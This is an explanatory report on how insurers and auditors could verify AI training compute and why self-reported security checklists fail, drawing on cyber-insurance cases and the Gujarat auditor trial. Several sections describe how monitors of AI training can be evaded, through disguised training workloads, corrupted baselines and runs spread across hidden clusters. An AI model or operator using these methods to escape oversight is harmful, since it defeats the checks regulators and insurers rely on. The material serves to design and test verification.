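Suppose a developer declares that it spent June training a customer-service model on 20,000 of the 100,000 chips in a building. The auditor needs evidence that this job ran, that the other 80,000 chips were not training something else, and that the developer was not also renting chips in another country. A developer with something to hide will exploit the weakest of these checks, so even perfect records from one building provide little assurance if nobody has asked about chips elsewhere.

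Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover every part of the auditor's job. They were writing about treaties, where a whole government might help to hide a violation. A company would find it harder to hide one from an insurer, since it has less power over its suppliers and staff than a state does. But an insurer has no intelligence agency, and it sees only what the operator has agreed to show.

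| Layer | What the auditor would use | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | Signed records, made by the chips, of the work they ran | Early versions exist, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar features |
| Network taps | A random sample of the data passing between chips | Needs new devices, and redesigned hardware for the strongest version |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements such as electricity use, plus re-runs of some declared work | Laboratory tests so far, though existing sites could add the sensors |
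| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready now |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between what people say | Ready now |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | In use, but only by governments |

An insurer could start interviewing staff this year, or require the operator to run a whistleblower programme. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. With that many people involved, some would probably notice a large run that their employer had not declared. It is much less certain that they would tell an insurer. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer people to be involved as AI systems take over engineering work.

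The technical layers don't depend on anyone's honesty in this way, but they are less developed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods reviewed needed years of research.

### How much computing a cluster could have done

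Compute accounting means comparing the computation a cluster could have done with the computation its operator has declared and shown. The basic formula is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into actual work. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, does about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and 1.3 × 10^27 in a year. An undeclared run of 10^26 operations, the threshold that Belfield discusses, would take up about a third of the 90-day total but only 8% of the year's.

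The auditor can count the chips and the days fairly accurately. Manufacturers publish the peak speed, although it depends on the number format. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers as with the 16-bit numbers that developers normally use for training. Utilisation is the hardest to estimate. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well the engineers have written the software.

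An auditor who knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50% can conclude that the cluster did between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The difference, 1.6 × 10^26 operations, is larger than the run the auditor is looking for. Over a year, the difference would be enough for six such runs.

Shorter accounting periods make an extra training run easier to detect. A run of 10^26 operations adds 13 percentage points to the cluster's average utilisation over 90 days, but only three points over a year, so an insurer that settled the account annually, as in Weil's comparison with payroll, would be more likely to miss it. The operator could remove the advantage of quarterly accounts by spreading the run over the whole year, but it would then wait a year for a model that the full cluster could train in 29 days.

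Repeated operations widen the margin further. Chips often redo part of a calculation during training because this is easier than storing the result and fetching it later. In each training step, a forward pass produces the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, calculates how to improve them. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform about four operations for every three that the training needs. A cluster that performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations may therefore have done only 2.3 × 10^26 operations' worth of training. The remaining 0.8 × 10^26 could be repeated calculations or most of an undeclared training run.

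An auditor can limit these uncertainties by assuming that the operator ran its declared work efficiently, then checking whether the chips were busy for longer than that work needed. Suppose the declared work comes to 2.3 × 10^26 operations and good engineers could reach 50% utilisation. The cluster should have finished in 53 days. If the chips were busy for all 90, the operator has 37 days to explain, which is enough time for another 1.6 × 10^26 operations. But an honest operator whose software reached only 30% would have needed 89 days for the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could help honest operators run their work more efficiently, so that fewer of them look guilty. An insurer's engineers would struggle to offer this help to a leading AI developer, which knows far more about the subject than they do.

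### Re-running a sample of the work

The totals mean little if the declared work is invented, so the auditor also has to test the declarations. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The auditor can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them with the declared code and data, and check whether the result is close to the later checkpoint.

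If a run has 1,000 such stretches and 100 of them are false, re-running 30 gives a 96% chance of including at least one false stretch. If only five are false, the chance is 14%. Baker and colleagues therefore want to add tests that take less computation and that every stretch has to pass. They list more than a dozen possible tests, but don't know which combination would be enough, and few researchers have tried them in experiments.

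Re-running even 3% of a run of 10^26 operations would take 3 × 10^24 operations, enough to keep 1,000 of the same chips busy for nearly three months. The auditor would also need the developer's code, data and model weights, all of which would be valuable to a rival. To protect them, researchers propose re-running the work on a separate cluster that both sides guard and that releases little more than a pass or fail result. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

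A successful re-run shows that the declared job produces the declared result, but not that the operator has counted the work correctly. The auditor still has to look for jobs listed twice and for claimed operations that a job did not need. Baker and colleagues think unneeded operations are harder to spot than duplicates.

### What electricity reveals about the amount of work

Every operation uses energy, so an auditor could try to estimate how much work the chips did from a meter outside them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures how much hidden work such a meter would fail to rule out on Nvidia A100 chips, as a share of what a chip could do at full speed in the declared number format.

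With only a meter and a check that the declared work used the right number format, the most work that could be hidden was somewhere between 41% and 116%. The researchers hid 41% in an experiment. The 116% is a theoretical ceiling, and it can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The meter can miss this much because the energy for one operation varies widely, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) across all formats and by a factor of two within the 16-bit format alone.

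The auditor can lower the ceiling by re-running the declared work to see how much energy it should take. This brought it down to 34% when the auditor also knew the chips' clock speed, but no method of checking clock speed is ready for use. Without that information, the ceiling stays near 100%. The lowest ceiling, 5.9%, required further assumptions about what sort of work the operator was hiding and how much power the chips used in the background.

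The ceiling for hidden training, which probably uses 16-bit numbers, is 66% of full capacity with the format check and 23% with re-running as well. On the example cluster, 23% of full capacity over 90 days is 1.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly enough for two undeclared runs. This estimate is rough because Kimpson and colleagues studied one type of chip and do not extend their figures to a whole site.

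### Recognising training by its pattern

An auditor can learn more from the pattern of the readings than from the total. Some sites are supposed to do nothing but run finished models for customers (inference), so any large training job there would be a violation. Four studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor could detect such a job. None tested the harder case of a training cluster, where the auditor would have to tell an undeclared training run from a declared one.

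Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from the counters built into Nvidia chips, which report things like temperature, power and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to recognise the runs that were training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time. They also disguised training in 20 ways and tested the program on each one without having shown it that disguise before. On the hardest disguises, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

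The program also misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. If a site had 100,000 chips serving customers and the program checked each chip once, it would wrongly flag about 3,000. A regulator or insurer could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

These counters cost nothing to read, but the operator's own software reports them, so an operator could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it. They are better suited to a cloud provider that wants to monitor its customers. An insurer that covered such a provider could ask it to keep the readings, if the customers' contracts allowed this.

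An auditor who uses their own sensor does not have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their program told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training is recognisable largely because the chip's power draw drops when it updates the model's weights at the end of each step.

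The researchers then made 680 more recordings, using four kinds of disguise. They tested the program on each disguise after it had practised on the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises. Under the hardest, it caught between 48% and 88%, or at least 98% after the researchers added a special rule. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run that normally took a month would take anywhere from six weeks to more than three months.

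A detector that is highly accurate in one laboratory may be less accurate in another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from the same type of chip. One detector labelled all the declared work of reading customers' prompts as training. The other accepted most of that work but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

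### Recording what the declared work looks like

For Kimpson's own monitor, the auditor first records the chip doing its declared work. The monitor then flags anything that differs from this baseline, so it needs no examples of training. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 with a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer work, typically three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

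That is an excellent result for one chip. At the same rate, monitoring 100,000 chips with a probe on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would need some way to combine the readings before sending anyone to investigate. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not involve AI. The monitor was in alarm almost all the time when the chip ran non-AI test programs that were not in the baseline.

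The method depends on a good baseline, which the inspector records while the chips do their declared work. If the inspector forgets to record part of that work, the mistake is usually obvious because the monitor raises alarms when the work is done later. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupted baseline is more dangerous because it may produce no alarms on declared work. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and miss it later.

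An honest mistake can have the same effect. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the monitor to recognise declared work, and another to set how unusual a reading had to be to trigger an alarm. When idle time appeared only in the second set, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms during declared work. The absence of alarms is therefore poor evidence that no hidden work took place.

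An insurer's engineer could reduce these risks by attending the recordings and spreading them over several days. A baseline from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same customer work on other days. The engineer should also run known training from time to time to check that the alarm goes off, although this does not expose every faulty baseline. This would be manageable at a site with a few steady jobs, but the work at a busy cloud site changes constantly, and the engineer would have to record every new kind of job.

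### One meter for the whole site

A meter on the site's main supply would be much cheaper than 100,000 probes. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. The site's power draw therefore rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), simulated this cycle and wrote a program to follow it as it sped up and slowed down. The program detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a site monitored continuously would have about three false alarms a day.

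The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An electricity bill gives only a monthly total, so it can't be used for this.

The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%. With that increase, a run of 10^26 operations would need between 1.9 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26. The example cluster does only 3.1 × 10^26 in 90 days, so disguising a run from the meter would make it much harder to hide from compute accounting.

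The weakness of this study is that all its data are synthetic. At a real site, other equipment with a similar cycle could set off the alarm. The simulation also relied on the cycle reaching the meter largely intact, but some sites smooth out their power draw to avoid disturbing the grid. The next step should be to put a suitable meter on a real training cluster, and an insurer could make that easier by offering a discount to the first operator that agrees.

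Scher and Thiergart favour making large training runs impractical, which would remove the need to detect them. Technicians would link chips into small groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections outside it. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. An inspector could test this limit in the same way as the cap on outgoing data that protects model weights. The method would suit a site that only serves customers, but would make a training cluster useless.

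### What an insurer could ask for now

Most of the records needed for a rough account of compute use already exist. An insurer could ask for them in the application or make providing them a condition of cover.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the insurer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip inventory | The most computing the site could do | The operator's list and a visit to check it |
| Power bills | Whether the declared chips explain the site's electricity use | Copies from the operator or its supplier |
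| Job logs | What the operator says ran, when, and on how many chips | The operator's consent, and the customers' if they own the logs |
| Contracts and invoices | Who rented chips, and for how many hours | Consent from the owner and its customers |
| Readings from chip counters | Signs of training on particular chips | Software access, and protection against false readings |
| A fast site meter or probes on chips | Signs of undeclared work | New equipment and the operator's consent |
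| Re-runs of sampled work | Whether declared jobs give the declared results | Code, data, weights and a secure cluster |

Records are most useful when they come from different companies. Cloud providers usually charge by the chip-hour, so the insurer can compare a provider's invoices with the developer's job logs. Suppose the invoices show that a developer rented 60,000 chips for 90 days, but its logs account for only 45,000. At 40% utilisation, the other 15,000 chips could have done 4.7 × 10^25 operations, almost half of a 10^26-operation run. There may be an innocent explanation, such as broken chips or a crashed job, but the insurer can ask the developer what those chips were doing. A developer that owns its chips has no such invoices, so the insurer would have to rely much more on the developer's own records.

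A power bill is better evidence of undeclared chips than of undeclared jobs. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts (an invented figure), 100,000 chips running constantly use 324 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A bill for 400 gigawatt-hours would suggest about 23,000 more chips, or some other large machine. But the bill for the declared chips might look much the same whichever model they were training.

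Job logs are the only paperwork that describes the work itself, but the operator writes them. They are still useful because an insurer that later finds a log was false may be able to refuse a claim or cancel the policy, depending on what the operator promised. An alarm from a power monitor would not be enough proof, but it would be a good reason to ask for that hour's logs and interview the engineers on duty.

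### Looking for hidden clusters

An inspection of one site cannot show what computing was done elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, while a developer could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. They suggest that inspectors may need to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. At the speeds in the example, one such site would take 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, but 20 of them working together at the same efficiency would take 29 days.

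Tracking every chip would require the cooperation of manufacturers and governments, but an insurer can ask the developer to list every cluster it owns or rents, and then compare the list with the developer's audited accounts. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost nearly $140 million, a large enough sum that the accounts should explain it. The insurer should also ask whether the stated purpose is plausible. As an example of an implausible one, Baker and colleagues describe an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations.

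Accounts can be false too, and an affiliate or a friendly government could pay for the chips. Satellite images help find large new sites, as Epoch AI's work shows, but they don't reveal which company is using the chips inside. Staff at chip suppliers and construction firms may know more, which is another reason for insurers and regulators to make whistleblowing easy.

### Whether the model is safe

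Even a complete and accurate account of the computing would not show whether the trained model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to work out whether a technical rule, such as a limit on the number of operations, prevents the harm it is meant to prevent. A model just below the limit may be dangerous if its developer used better methods or chose dangerous training data, while one above it may be harmless. As methods improve, developers need less computing to build an equally capable model, so a limit that was sensible one year may be too high the next.

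The records can make safety testing more reliable. If an auditor has checked which model a run produced, a tester can confirm that the developer has sent that model and not a more cautious version. The tester must then find out what the model can do, for example whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of such tests was at an early stage, and that some important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even if the auditor was sure to be testing the right model.

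## Why do self-reported checklists fail?

An insurer that relies on a checklist gets the customer's own account of its security, and usually nobody checks that account until there is a claim. Some answers are false, and others are true but leave out the weakness that lets a thief in. Cyber insurers have used such forms for years, so their experience is the best guide to how the forms would work for operators of training clusters.

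### How the form works

A company that wants cyber insurance fills in an application with dozens of questions. Typical questions, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), are whether the company encrypts its data, uses multi-factor authentication, patches its software regularly and has a plan for responding to an attack. A senior manager signs the form. The insurer rejects companies that lack a required control and offers terms to the rest. It may not look at the answers again unless the company makes a claim.

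In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which controls worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their demands every year. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve security.

One reason given for these failures is that a yes-or-no answer hides how well a control is set up. A company may encrypt its data badly, or turn on multi-factor authentication but forget a few old accounts. In May 2021 a ransomware attack (criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment) shut down Colonial Pipeline, the largest oil pipeline in the United States. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. More insurers then began to require multi-factor authentication, as JD Supra (2022) notes,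 but a company with one such forgotten account could easily tick "yes".

This also helps explain why insurers set prices crudely, based on a company's revenue and industry, as described earlier. An insurer that can't tell good encryption from bad has no basis for offering a discount for good encryption.

Data on past losses also goes out of date quickly, because attackers change their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Encryption helps stop thieves from reading stolen files, but it doesn't stop ransomware, because criminals can lock files that the owner has already encrypted. An honest "yes" to the encryption question therefore became less useful to insurers. A form for training clusters could become outdated in the same way if its questions covered only human intruders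 and not an AI model working inside the site.

Insurers could inspect more closely, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that brokers and clients press them to keep assessments light, and an insurer that refuses may lose customers to one that agrees. Small policies also bring in too little to fund inspections. At the typical rates that Trout gives, a policy with a $1 million limit brings in $500 to $5,000 a year, which would hardly pay for an engineer's visit. At the same rates, a $500 million policy on a training cluster would bring in up to $2.5 million. An insurer collecting that much could afford an inspection if it could find engineers with the right expertise, so the poor record of questionnaires at ordinary companies is weaker evidence about training clusters than it first appears.

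### Travelers v. International Control Services

In March 2022 the president of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, signed an application for cyber insurance from Travelers. The company had 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. One of the forms dealt only with multi-factor authentication. The company stated that it used this control for administrative or privileged access, meaning accounts that can change its systems.

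The policy, which Reed Smith (2022) values at $1 million, took effect on 4 April, and the company suffered a ransomware attack in May. Travelers said its investigation found that multi-factor authentication protected only the firewall. It denied the claim and in July asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported that this might be one of the first court filings of its kind.

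No judge decided whether Travelers was right. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that in August the two sides jointly asked the court to rescind the policy, leaving the insured company with no cover for any past or future claim. The case therefore doesn't establish that the statement was false, or that whoever signed it knew it was.

The company had also told Travelers in its application that hackers had broken in once before, in December 2020. According to Travelers, the hackers had used an administrator's username and password. The company said it had since improved its security. A single test of an administrator's login would have shown whether it had fixed that weakness. A more recent form would not have helped, because the answers were only about two months old when the second attack came.

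Rescinding the policy saved Travelers up to $1 million and probably made other applicants read the form more carefully, but it did nothing to protect the server before the attack. Rescission also affects only customers who claim. Suppose 100 customers give the same wrong answer and two of them are attacked in a year. The other 98 keep paying for cover that might be rescinded, and neither they nor the insurer learns that the answer was wrong. The insurer may even profit from the wrong answers, since it collects 100 premiums and can contest both claims.

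The threat of a check after a loss, which Ben-Shahar and Logue argued keeps every applicant honest, as described earlier, can deter only people who know that their answer is wrong. A chief executive who trusts a mistaken report from the IT department will sign anyway.

For liability cover, the threat of rescission may not deter even a deliberate lie. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, with $400 million and a $500 million policy, owes $2 billion to the victims of a theft of model weights. The victims receive $900 million if the insurer pays, but only $400 million if it rescinds the policy. The firm is bankrupt either way, so the victims bear the whole $500 million loss from its false answer. Rescission is a much better deterrent for a $300 million claim, because the firm would have to pay it with three-quarters of its own assets.

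### Five faults, in a data centre

| Fault | What the operator puts on the form | What an inspector might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False answer | Guards search every bag that leaves the chip halls | The night shift has no guards |
| True but uninformative answer | We encrypt the model weights | The key is on the same server, so a thief can take both |
| Expired answer | One cable leaves the weight enclave | A technician added a second cable in March |
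| Control chosen because it is easy to tick | All staff take a yearly security course | Nothing limits how fast data can leave the site |
| Thin records | We investigate every intrusion | Lawyers kept the findings out of writing, so nobody can tell which control failed |

More honesty would fix only the first of these faults. The insurer could reduce the second by asking better questions, such as where the operator keeps the encryption key, but it would need someone who knows why each question matters.

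The last fault makes the others harder to correct. If an insurer never learns whether a limit on outgoing data was working during a theft, it can't tell whether to ask about that limit next year. Operators will then keep choosing the yearly course because it is cheaper.

### What outsiders found when they checked

American defence contracting offers a rare direct comparison between a company's own score and an outsider's. Many contractors have to score themselves against a federal list of security controls, on a scale from -203 to 110. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but an outside consultant gave it -142 in July 2022. According to The Record, the consultant found that the company failed to comply with 78% of the controls.

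The company admitted to both scores in a settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It also admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from 2018 to early 2023, although its security could still have worsened in the 18 months between the scores. It did not admit to knowing in 2021 that its score was wrong. It knew by July 2022 but did not correct the score until 11 months later, after investigators had served it with a subpoena.

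A larger case ended in November 2026, when ILC Dover and a sister company agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) describes allegations that the companies' own consultants had told them dozens of controls were missing, which would have meant scores of -59 and 21, and that the companies reported neither score.

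The government chose which cases to pursue, so these can't show how common false scores are. But the MORSECORP case shows how much two assessments of one company can differ. The defence department's certification programme includes outside assessments, but the department paused them for review in the summer of 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026).

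### An invented inspector

A certificate from an outside body should be more reliable than the operator's word, but only if that body exists. From 2012 to 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, paid about $10.7 million to use a data centre in Beltsville, Maryland, owned by a company called AiNET. The site came with letters from "Uptime Council" certifying it as Tier IV, the highest reliability rating, which requires 99.995% uptime, or no more than about 26 minutes of downtime a year.

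The SEC's inspector general found that AiNET's chief executive had created Uptime Council and drafted the letters, according to SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026). The name resembles that of the Uptime Institute, a real company that certifies data centres. A grand jury indicted the chief executive in 2024. The criminal case led to a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2026, rather than a conviction, with $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty. In August the former chief executive also agreed to pay $1.8 million to resolve the government's civil claims, according to NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims*.

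The Justice Department and AiNET's lawyer still disagree about how much the false certificate mattered. The department referred to problems with security, cooling and power at the site during the contract, in a statement quoted in *Justice Department Indicts Tech CEO for Falsifying Security Certifications* (Schneier on Security, 2024). AiNET's lawyer replies in *The Justice Department in its press release allowed the SEC to hide* (Davis, 2026) that no data was lost, and that the SEC inspected the building itself before awarding the contract, which it then renewed every year.

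If Davis is right about the inspection, both casual visits and paperwork can mislead. A visitor can count the generators but can't easily tell whether the site would keep running if one failed. An insurer should test that, and should phone the certifying body before relying on the letter.

### The allegations against Delve

The best-known dispute over templated reports concerns Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers published *Delve* under the name DeepDelver, describing the company's product as little more than template documents to adopt and sign. The group had a leaked spreadsheet of draft reports and, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*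 (2026) summarises a further allegation that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing.

Delve denies these allegations. It says it has never signed an audit report and that independent auditors are responsible for the conclusions (quoted in Infinity Compliance, 2026). Similar wording alone would not prove much, because small software companies often rent the same cloud services and protect them in the same ways. Identical test results would be harder to explain. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests being suspicious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report no incidents.

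Insurers are well placed to notice this because they receive reports from many customers and can compare them with a simple program. They have good reason to do so, because a customer that bought a worthless report in good faith would tell its insurer that an auditor had tested its controls.

### Trout's reply

Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to price the risk of one AI company's technology, but argues that they can still insist on safeguards. An insurer can refuse customers who lack multi-factor authentication without knowing how much it reduces the risk. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Trout adds that a regulator would also struggle to price the risk.

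Cyber insurers have had some success with this approach. They now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that looks for signs of intrusion on each computer). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. But Travelers had required multi-factor authentication from International Control Services too. Requiring a control gets more companies to buy it, but the insurer must still find out whether they have switched it on everywhere.

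For that, Trout points to the continuous scanning mentioned earlier, and to partnerships with cloud companies that already hold much of the information insurers want. A scan from outside can find an exposed login page or out-of-date software within hours. It is much less useful for the best-protected part of a training cluster, because it can't reach an enclave with no internet connection. The insurer would need telemetry (regular readings from the equipment itself) there, such as a daily signed list of accounts without multi-factor authentication. A cloud provider could supply this for a customer's accounts, but it is a less independent source about a site it owns.

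Trout's figures don't show whether insurers that check in these ways have fewer losses, because the figures cover the whole industry. In 2017 cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims, even though one attack that year, NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, so they had charged more than enough. But this ratio measures pricing and is weak evidence about security, since it would stay the same if attacks and premiums both doubled. The 2017 figure also came just two years before the ransomware surge that caught insurers unprepared.

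A proper test would compare claims from scanned and unscanned customers of similar size in the same industry. Ideally, it would assign the scans at random, since careful companies are more likely to agree to them. The closest evidence in Trout's research is the study of monitored drivers described earlier, but hard braking is much easier to detect than a badly stored encryption key.

### Spot checks and penalties

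Insurers could also keep the form and check some of the answers. An operator that falsely claims to have a safeguard costing $5 million a year saves that amount. If the insurer checks one customer in ten each year, the penalty for lying must exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable on average. If it checks everyone, the penalty only needs to exceed $5 million. Checking everyone is unrealistic for thousands of small businesses but quite feasible for a few dozen training clusters.

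The operator must not be able to stage the check. In December 2025 prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with hiding from outside assessors that a cloud platform was missing access controls and monitoring. According to GSA OIG, the inspector general of the US government's purchasing agency, the indictment alleges that the manager told others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. The charges are unproven. An insurer can guard against this kind of concealment by choosing which accounts and machines to check and giving little notice.

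An insurer or inspector must also be willing to refuse a customer that can't produce evidence. ProPublica reports that federal reviewers spent years asking Microsoft for proof of how one of its government cloud products encrypted data. They never got what they wanted, and the government authorised the product anyway.

Unlike rescission, penalties for misstatement have the great advantage of not depending on an attack. The US government recovered $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements in 2025, and a senior official quoted in Mondaq's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory* (2026) said such cases rest on misrepresentations and are "not about data breaches". Whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases settled since 2021, by Arnold & Porter's count. The law gives them a strong incentive by granting them a share of the money, and MORSECORP's whistleblower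 received $851,000.

That law covers false claims for government money, so it would not normally apply to a lie told to a private insurer. An insurer could offer its own reward for reports from staff, but it would struggle to impose similar fines, because courts are reluctant to enforce a contractual penalty far above the insurer's loss. Even a settlement the size of MORSECORP's would be less than the $5 million the operator in the example saves in one year.

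Penalties can also discourage a company from correcting an honest mistake. The Justice Department tries to avoid this by giving credit to companies that come forward, as in *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. An insurer could promise that an operator who corrects a wrong answer within, say, 30 days of discovering it will stay covered while making the repair. International Control Services might then have had a reason to recheck its administrator accounts in April.

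## Who chooses and pays the inspector, and how much does it matter?

Who chooses and pays the inspector matters a lot. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, false passes fell by 80% when factories no longer chose or paid their own auditors and other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' readings. Most outside assessors of AI companies work under terms closer to the old arrangement. The company picks the assessor and negotiates what the assessor may see. An insurer could send its own inspector, but the operator picks the insurer, so some pressure to be lenient would remain.

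### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who measures its wastewater and chimney gases in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. Before the trial began in 2009, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

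Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different audit system on 473 factories. About half of the factories, picked at random, were each randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of these auditors' readings without warning, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

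Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories still under the old system. At these factories, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes, which put pollution below the legal limit when it was really above. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over. Auditors most often reported readings just under the limit, which look less suspicious than very clean ones.

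False passes fell by 80% under the new system. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued, as shown by the suspiciously large number of readings just under the limit.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also account for part of the average fall. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and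 0.14 standard deviations.

| Result | What probably caused it | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False passes fell by 80% | All four changes together | Strong: a randomised comparison |
| Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year | Paying for accuracy | Moderate: the bonus reached every factory in the new system at the same time |
| Auditors became more accurate at old-system factories after a surprise visit to one of their clients | Fear of another visit | Tentative |
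| The dirtiest factories polluted less | Honest reports together with the regulator's penalties | Strong for the fall, weaker for the explanation |

The trial cannot show what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that either would have done much. An auditor with a higher fee and no supervision could keep the money or pass some of it back to the factory. An auditor who faced repeat visits but depended on factories for work would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

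A reading of smoke or waste water is also easier to repeat than most judgements about AI. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer one the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors. Even so, this evidence is much better than any that exists about auditors of AI companies. The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its benefits at $7,300.

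### Would licensed verifiers compete on leniency?

Weil expects the licensed verifiers known as IVOs to behave like the old Gujarat auditors, because developers would typically choose and pay them. A developer could hire whichever IVO graded most leniently, so competition would make IVOs lax instead of improving them as intended. If a certificate also protected the developer from lawsuits, the developer would have a reason to do little more than the certificate required.

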